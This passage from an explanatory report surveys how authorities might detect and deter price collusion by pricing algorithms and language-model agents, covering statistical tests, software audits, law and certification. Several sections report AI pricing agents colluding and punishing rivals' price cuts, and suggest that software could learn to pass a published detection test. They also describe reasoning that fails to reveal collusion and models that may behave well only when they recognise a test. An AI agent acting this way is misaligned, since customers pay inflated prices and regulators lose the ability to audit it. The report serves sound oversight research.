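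The other test compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. If the firms were competing, the two groups should be alike in every respect, including how often they already held the contract. Chassang and Kawai checked this on auctions to supply milk to schools in Ohio, where dairies around Cincinnati are known to have colluded in the 1980s by letting each keep its existing customers. Outside Cincinnati, narrow winners and narrow losers were about equally likely to be the current supplier. Around Cincinnati, roughly three quarters or more of the narrow winners were the current supplier, compared with about a fifth of the narrow losers. The test distinguished a known cartel from its neighbours, which is stronger validation than most methods for detecting collusion by pricing algorithms have had.

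Colluding firms can learn to pass a test for collusion. After an intervention, Kawai and Nakabayashi's test no longer rejected the hypothesis that the affected firms were competing. Other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had changed their bids to hide it. Software trained to maximise profit while avoiding detection by a published test might do the same.

These tests work because the auction's rules determine who wins. In a shop or an online market, the observer would have to model how customers respond to prices, and an error in the model could look like collusion.

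### When the observer has only prices

*Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) is an early attempt to detect collusion without knowing costs or demand. Its regulator sees two sellers' prices and a shared disturbance to demand, such as the weather. The regulator looks for the demand that brings the observed prices closest to equilibrium, then examines the remaining gaps. The null hypothesis is that the sellers compete imperfectly, with gaps that follow a known type of distribution.

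Hespanhol and Aswani simulated one competing pair and one colluding pair at each of eight sample sizes from 10 to 500. The test never rejected competition for the competing pairs, and rejected it for the colluding pairs at every size except 10. The conditions were favourable because the regulator knew the general form of both the demand and the sellers' mistakes. Competitors that made a different pattern of mistakes could also fail the test, and Hespanhol and Aswani stress that a rejection isn't proof of collusion.

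Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, consider the people who configure the software. A Q-learning seller has three settings: how fast it learns, how often it tries a random price, and its discount factor. If each designer picks the settings that earn its own firm the most, given the other firm's settings, the two designers' choices form a Nash equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues regard prices that could only come from other settings as evidence that the designers coordinated.

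To find this equilibrium, they tried ten values for each of three settings, giving 1,000 configurations per seller and a million pairs. They ran every pair 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time, in a market where the seller with the lower price takes all the customers. The only equilibrium had a learning rate of 0.12, a random price in about 28 per cent of rounds and a discount factor of 0.22. Two such sellers would need a discount factor more than twice as high to sustain a high price by threatening a price war. Prices at this equilibrium fluctuated and were only slightly above the competitive level.

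In the proposed test, the observer rejects the hypothesis that the designers acted independently unless the prices are noisy, similarly distributed for both sellers and close to the bottom of the range. Carissimo and colleagues suggest comparing the observed prices with simulated ones, using a standard test for whether two samples have the same distribution.

This is a long way from a usable test. It assumes that both sellers use a particular kind of Q-learning, and it leaves open how much noise is enough. It would also reject when two sellers hold steadily to the competitive price, because no pair of individually optimal settings produced steady prices. And high prices from badly chosen settings don't show that the designers talked to each other, since one of them may have copied the settings from a published paper.

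### When the observer can question the software

An observer with access to the pricing software can find out how it would respond to prices that never occurred. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) suppose that an authority can freeze each seller's software and check what price it would post after every possible combination of recent prices. The authority needs no information about demand, costs or how the software was trained.

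The audit then draws a strategy graph. Each point is a combination of recent prices, and an arrow leads from it to the combination that the sellers would post next. The arrows always lead eventually to a resting point or a repeating cycle. If the graph has separate pieces, the audit examines the largest one.

The idea is that a cartel has to punish before it forgives, so many routes back to the high price should pass through the same low-price point. The audit counts how many starting points have a route through any one such bottleneck, including the bottleneck itself. For A and B, with a memory of one round, there are four points:

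| Both agents' strategy | After both post High | After one posts High and one Low | After both post Low | Starting points routed through the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always post Low | Both Low | Both Low | Both Low | 1 of 3 |
| Punish for one round | Both High | Both Low | Both High | 3 of 3 |
| Grim trigger | Both High | Both Low | Both Low | 1 of 2 |

With one round of punishment, every route back to High passes through the point where both post Low. Competition has no such bottleneck.

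Grim trigger also has no arrow leading back to the high price, because its punishment never ends. The high price sits in a small piece of its own, and the largest piece contains only Low, so the audit classifies the pair as competitors. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found the same in a game with three prices and 101 equilibria. Of the 28 equilibria that the audit would class as competitive, 27 contained a grim trigger. The test-then-punish strategies of Capitaine and colleagues also punish forever, so this audit would probably overlook them.

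The method works better on the strategies that Q-learning finds. Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The size of the bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with a standard index of collusive profit. The number of arrows leading directly to the resting point correlated at −0.67, since collusive pairs seldom return to the high price directly. The correlation for the bottleneck was 0.73 among pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 and close to zero among those at 0.1, where hardly any pair colluded.

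They also matched sellers trained at a discount factor of 0.95 with unfamiliar partners. The average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14 because the sellers had learned to collude only with their training partners. Across the original and rematched pairs together, the bottleneck measure still correlated with profit at 0.69, which makes it less likely that the measure merely reflects the discount factor used in training.

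Correlations of this size can help an authority choose which sellers to investigate, but they can't decide a case. No cut-off holds across markets, and a bottleneck can come from the software's arbitrary responses to prices that rarely came up in training. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose using the audit as a first screen, alongside evidence from actual prices.

The number of questions also grows very quickly with memory. For A and B, a memory of ten rounds gives about a million combinations, and a memory of 100 rounds gives more than 10⁶⁰. A running test depends only on the count of each agent's Highs and Lows, but an authority would have to know this in advance to ask the right questions. If the software randomises, each point has several possible successors, and the measures would need to be redefined.

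### One record, several explanations

Suppose A and B have posted High in each of the last 1,000 rounds. They may be following grim trigger, so that each would punish the other for posting Low. They may post High out of fixed habit, and would ignore a Low. Or both may have a mistaken model of demand, and believe that undercutting would earn 0.6 when it would earn 1. High then seems the best reply to High, even to an agent that cares only about the current round. Since neither ever tries Low, neither discovers the mistake.

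All three pairs would produce exactly this record with certainty, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however long the record. Only the first pair would punish a Low, but no Low occurs while cooperation holds.

Random profiles do little to give the agents away, even though they produce Lows all the time. A pair that follows the 0.8 profile out of habit and a pair that follows it under the running test of Capitaine and colleagues, with γ = 0.05, produce records with identical probabilities until the test raises a false alarm. For at least 95 per cent of honest pairs, it never does. So if an outsider's test wrongly flags a habitual pair as enforced at most 5 per cent of the time, it can correctly flag an enforced pair at most 10 per cent of the time, even with an endless record. This limit falls further as the agents make false punishment rarer.

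Agents that test in batches eventually expose themselves through a false punishment, since a sudden permanent switch to Low would be hard to explain as habit. But with blocks of 1,000 rounds, the outsider would wait about 163 million rounds on average to see one.

A record also shows only one of the ways the software might have behaved. Hartline, Wang and Zhang give the example of a seller that secretly tosses a coin at the start and runs either a collusive or a competitive algorithm from then on. The authority sees only the actions of the algorithm that the coin selected. They use this example to prove that no audit of a single record can reliably estimate an algorithm's average regret over all its possible runs. Their own audit judges only what the seller actually did.

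This effectively replaces the question of collusion with an easier one. Under their proposal, a seller that prices out of habit or by mistake fails the audit along with one that colludes. They defend this by arguing that good pricing algorithms are readily available. A legislature could adopt such a rule, but it would then be requiring sellers to price well, and a failed audit would be weak evidence of collusion.

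To identify enforcement, an observer needs something to disturb the market. A forced deviation is the cleanest way, but a change in the rules sometimes works too. Suppose a new rule raised the payoff when A and B both post Low from 0.3 to 0.6. Punishment would be milder, and the β needed to sustain High with grim trigger would rise from 0.43 to 0.75. Agents with a β of 0.6 would have to stop colluding, while agents that post High from habit would keep posting it.

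Chassang and Kawai report that when Japanese municipalities introduced minimum prices for public contracts, which limit how severe a price war can be, bids fell in auctions where firms had probably been colluding. A minimum price should not lower bids among competing firms, so the fall suggests that fear of price wars had been keeping bids high.

They found a similar effect when Japan's infrastructure ministry began scoring proposals on quality as well as price. Competing firms should have charged more, but prices fell. The scores were subjective and hard to predict, so a cartel could no longer be sure that its chosen firm would win. In both cases, the researchers learned about enforcement by observing what happened when enforcement became harder.

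## How often would an outside test accuse honest agents, and what should follow an alarm?

Suppose an authority monitors 1,000 markets in which AI agents set prices, and the agents in 50 of them are colluding. Its test raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of competitive markets and detects 80 per cent of collusive ones. The test will flag about 40 collusive markets and 48 competitive ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

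An alarm still raises the probability that a market is collusive from 5 to 46 per cent. But the 46 per cent figure depends on how common collusion is, which nobody knows. If only 5 of the 1,000 markets were collusive, the test would flag 4 of them and about 50 competitive ones.

The authority could use a stricter test. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent and still detected 80 per cent of collusive markets, only about one alarm in nine would be false. However, a stricter test demands stronger evidence, so with the same data it also misses more collusion. For a test statistic that follows a normal distribution, the numbers are:

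| False-alarm rate | Collusive markets flagged (of 50) | Competitive markets flagged (of 950) | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 54% |
| 0.5%, same data | 23 | 5 | 17% |
| 0.1%, same data | 14 | 1 | 7% |

The authority would need about 90 per cent more data to detect 80 per cent of collusive markets at the 0.5 per cent level. In a market with frequent sales it could wait for that data, but waiting helps only if competitive markets behave as the null hypothesis predicts, and they often don't.

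### Honest agents that move together

Competitors' prices can move together because the same events affect them all. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher during the week and set their prices accordingly. An authority can adjust for the day of the week, but not for information it doesn't have. If two sellers buy the same demand forecast, their prices will rise and fall together for reasons an outsider can't see.

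Agents may also make similar choices because they run on the same model. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* measured this effect with 20 language models from 19 developers. The researchers gave each model three prompts, which made 60 agents, and had them bid in simulated auctions for 200 rounds. They then removed the part of each bid that could be explained by six features of the auctioned order, such as its size and urgency. What remained had an average correlation of 0.053 between agents running on the same model (95 per cent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between agents on different models.

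Adjusting for only two of the six features raised the correlations to 0.110 and 0.023. An observer with less information will seem to find more coordination, even between unrelated models.

A correlation of 0.053 is so small that a standard test would need about 2,200 rounds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it in a single pair. But an authority watching an online market could collect that many rounds quickly, and with enough data the test would flag every pair with such a correlation, including pairs whose owners had never heard of each other. The correlation varied between developers, from 0.17 to slightly below zero, and faded when the models sampled their answers more randomly.

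The researchers found much stronger correlations in a real market. On the Ethereum blockchain, specialised firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added next. The data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids. Some operators bid under several names, which is lawful, so the researchers left out pairs of names they could trace to one operator. A screen would have to ignore every correlation below 0.81 to flag no more than 5 per cent of the remaining pairs. When the researchers also left out pairs that submitted bids at the same times, this threshold fell to 0.50.

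Among 55 pairs with long shared records, using about thirty times as many rounds cut the correlation that chance alone could produce from 0.153 to 0.028. But the threshold needed to leave 95 per cent of these pairs unaccused fell only from 0.91 to 0.89, because the pairs' actions really were correlated.

The researchers call this population lawful or unattributed because nobody has linked these pairs to a conspiracy. If some of them were colluding, the floor for honest pairs would be lower. Block builders also don't use language models to bid, so the floor in a market of language-model agents could be quite different. The number of pairs would be a problem in either market, because 39 bidders form 741 pairs and a screen that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest pairs could accuse about 37 of them.

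The authority can't avoid the problem by examining each agent separately. If A and B each post High in 80 per cent of rounds, they both post High in 64 per cent of rounds when they choose independently, and in up to 80 per cent when they don't. Each agent's own record can be the same in both cases, so a test based on only one agent's prices flags dependent agents no more often than independent ones, however long the record. To detect dependence, the authority must compare the agents' records and then decide how much correlation is normal.

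### Parallel prices and the law

Even a correct alarm might not reveal anything illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements between firms. According to Hartline and colleagues, courts found illegal collusion without any explicit agreement in 1939 and 1946, but more recent decisions require one.

A court can infer an agreement from parallel prices plus other circumstances that tend to exclude independent action, which lawyers call plus factors. Typical examples are secret meetings between rivals, or a price rise that would have made no sense for a firm unless it knew the others would follow.

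A statistical test would rarely supply a plus factor. It might show that A gives up profit whenever it posts High, but A's expectation that B would otherwise retaliate explains that without any agreement. The test would then have detected tacit collusion, which is lawful.

European Union law also requires more than high prices to establish a violation. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) cover cooperation between competitors. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a legal guide, identifies two uses of pricing software that the guidelines treat as likely to resemble a cartel. Competitors may agree to use the same pricing algorithm, or they may knowingly use the same outside tool, which passes sensitive information between them. Independent use of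 software that relies on public data is lawful in principle, though the guide found almost no precedents.

The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) notes that worse market outcomes alone would not establish an infringement. Firms could be liable if their pricing tools communicated unlawfully with one another, but the guidelines don't explain what counts as communication between them. For example, an agent that briefly raises its price to see whether its rival follows might be communicating or experimenting.

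### California and RealPage

California's new law on pricing algorithms, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade (Counsel Stack, *California § 16729*, 2025). It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others to adopt its recommendations. The definition covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). An earlier draft would have banned any pricing algorithm that used competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that ban (CalMatters, *AB 325*, 2025).

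If A and B both ran on the same language model and fed it each other's prices, they might well be using a common pricing algorithm. But they wouldn't break this law without an agreement or coercion.

The larger change in AB 325 is to what a plaintiff must show at the start of a case. A complaint needs facts that make an agreement plausible, but it doesn't need facts that tend to exclude independent action. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with the stricter federal standard. A statistical screen could therefore help a California plaintiff get past the first stage and obtain a rival's software and records, though the plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

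The best-known American case about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose products recommend rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers. It alleged that competing landlords had agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use it to align their rents. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out a proposed settlement with these terms, among others:

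- When recommending a rent, the software may not use confidential data from competing properties, apart from narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

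The court had apparently not entered this judgment by 6 July 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another defendant, Willow Bridge, still referred to its entry as a future event. *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reported that the same court had approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March.

Renters brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A Tennessee federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. Before the approval, the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, stated that the court had not decided who was right.

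We can learn little about A and B from these settlements. The government and the renters alleged agreements between landlords, and the government's case relied on shared confidential data. Two agents that only watch each other's public prices have no agreement and share no confidential data.

### Should tacit coordination stay lawful?

One reason for tolerating tacit coordination is that courts don't know what to order instead. Hartline and colleagues quote Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, who wrote in 1988 that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A firm can hardly set its prices without considering how its competitors will react. Competing firms also watch and match one another's prices, so banning this could punish ordinary competition. And if people can rarely keep prices high without talking, tolerating tacit coordination does little harm.

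*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, challenges the last of these reasons. It argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is difficult and unstable for people, which isn't true for AI agents. On this view, treating software like a human manager would ignore the reason for the rule. Opponents reply that firms may lawfully follow a price leader, and that software shouldn't face a stricter standard for doing the same.

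The experiments so far only partly support the paper's premise. GPT-5.2 punished price cuts but seldom settled on a price that suited both sellers, and differences between agents often lowered prices. Tacit collusion may be easier for AI agents than for people, but it isn't yet reliable.

AI also changes the other reasons for tolerating tacit collusion. A remedy is easier to imagine for software than for a manager, because an authority can copy a program, test it and require changes. But collusion may become harder to tell from competition if many firms use the same few models, since honest agents will then behave more alike. A legislature that banned tacit collusion by AI agents would therefore have a better remedy but risk more false accusations.

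### Fines, investigations and audits

The simplest policy would be to fine every market that fails the test. Suppose each cartel gains g a year. With the original test, colluding raises the yearly risk of a fine from 5 to 80 per cent, so a fine of g/0.75, or about 1.33g, is enough to deter collusion.

If the fine deters all collusion, all 1,000 markets compete. The test still flags 50 honest markets a year, and they pay about 67g in total fines, more than the 50g the cartels used to gain. Like Green and Porter's cartel, the authority would have to keep punishing even though it knew every alarm was false.

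An alarm could instead lead to an investigation. If investigators confirmed 80 per cent of the collusive cases and condemned 5 per cent of the honest ones, the 88 alarms would end in 32 correct findings and two or three wrong ones. This assumes the investigators' mistakes are unrelated to the screen's. If a shared demand forecast had set off a false alarm, a second analysis of the same prices would probably repeat the error.

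The investigators therefore need a different kind of evidence. For software, the best source is the program itself, which they can copy and confront with a rival's price cut, as Tran and Yu did in their experiments. A firm's instructions to its agent are less useful. In the position paper's experiments, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a market where the competitive price was 1.47. Told to maximise profit, it charged 1.67 on average. Told also to avoid collusion, it charged 1.90, and the firms earned less as well. The instruction would look innocent in an investigation, but customers paid more. (GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.)

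Written reasoning was no better as evidence. By adjusting the small model's internal activity, the researchers moved its profits from almost the competitive level to 78 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. Seven language models then rated how collusive its reasoning looked, and their ratings did not track the change in profits.

The audit that Hartline and colleagues propose would run continually on data from the real market, so it doesn't require predicting how software will behave there. But if each audit wrongly fails an honest seller 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, an honest seller audited every three months has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once in five years. A running test with a lifetime limit on false alarms would cap that chance, but it would detect collusion more slowly.

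### Certification before use

The position paper proposes that AI agents pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. The test scenarios would have to be secret and change often, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Examiners would pair each agent with copies of itself and with a range of competitive and collusive partners. They would judge it by its prices and profits, not by its reasoning. To pass, an agent would have to price close to the competitive level and not just earn low profits, because an agent can overcharge customers and still earn little. Any later change to the prompt or model would void the agent's certificate.

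The test must pair each agent with varied partners, because an agent could pass with one set of partners and collude with another. Tran and Yu's agents learned very different responses to price cuts depending on their training partner, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn's Q-learning agents mostly stopped colluding when paired with agents they had not trained with.

Hartline and colleagues object that examiners can test pricing software in only a tiny fraction of the situations it will meet. Software might also behave well only during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did in emissions tests. The position paper acknowledges this danger for models that can recognise a test, and suggests looking for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. It outlines principles for certification but leaves the design of a full test to others, so nobody knows how many honest agents would fail or how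 many collusive ones would pass.

Willow Bridge's proposed judgment in the RealPage litigation already includes a narrower kind of certification. If the company uses another company's pricing software, it must generally get the vendor to certify that the software follows the settlement's rules, including those on confidential data. An examiner can check what data a program uses more easily than how it will behave against unknown rivals. But the certificate would not show whether the program had learned to punish price cuts.

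### An experiment with automatic penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties triggered automatically by market data. Two language-model agents each decided how much of two goods to produce. They could collude by dividing the market, with each agent concentrating on one good. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model or mixed pairs.

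The researchers compared three sets of rules. Some agents had no rules beyond those of the market, some received a written ban on collusion, and others faced a "governance graph", a published scheme that moves a firm from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension, with routes back for good behaviour. Software applied the scheme by checking for signs such as synchronised moves and high concentration. Fines ranged from 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

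Each condition had 90 runs. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level:

| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% | $79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% | $76,711 |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 6% | $66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had little overall effect and raised the score for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

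The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Yet 43 runs ended with only mild signs of collusion, and the software must have acted in at least 34 of these. It may have stopped firms that had begun to collude, which would be a success, or it may have penalised firms that were barely colluding. The experiment can't show which happened, because it had no group of firms known to be competing on which to measure false alarms.

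The theory behind the scheme has the same gap. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that penalties deter collusion if

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers a penalty and S is the expected loss from it. But as with the agents' own punishments, only the extra risk from colluding deters. If colluding firms had an 80 per cent chance of a penalty and competing firms a 60 per cent chance, this formula would overstate the deterrent fourfold.

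Another weakness is that the researchers scored collusion using the same two quantities the software monitored, concentration and specialisation, and the agents received notices about what was monitored. An agent could therefore lower its score by spreading its production across both goods without competing harder. The fall in profits suggests a real change, but fines probably account for some of the fall.

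A similar idea had little effect in the position paper's pricing game. A language model acting as a warden could fine the sellers, but their profits fell only from 44 to 39 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The weaker effect may be due to the size of the fines, which were only a few per cent of profits and far smaller than those in the governance graph.

### Changing the market instead

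An authority can also make collusion harder without deciding who is guilty. It might limit how much sellers can see of each other's past prices, or encourage them to use different software from one another. This avoids false accusations but burdens every firm, including honest ones. Hiding past prices, for example, would make it harder for a competitive seller to respond to its market.

The RealPage terms work partly this way. They bar the software from using the same substitute data for competing properties with different owners in one metropolitan area. This removes one source of correlated rents whether or not the landlords intended to collude.

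*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* proposes that regulators count how many independent decision-makers a market contains. In one day of Ethereum data, 40 bidding names seemed to compete. By a standard concentration index, based on how often each name held the highest bid, the market was equivalent to one with about 15 equal competitors. When the researchers grouped the names by known operator, that number fell to between four and five. Five pairs of names had correlations as high as 0.99 and almost never outbid each other, and each pair belonged to a single operator. A collusion screen would have flagged these pairs first, although an operator may lawfully bid under several names.

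The same count could apply to pricing agents that share a model, but someone would have to decide how similar agents must be to be treated as one decision-maker. The average correlation between agents on the same model is only 0.053, so treating them as one would greatly overstate their similarity.
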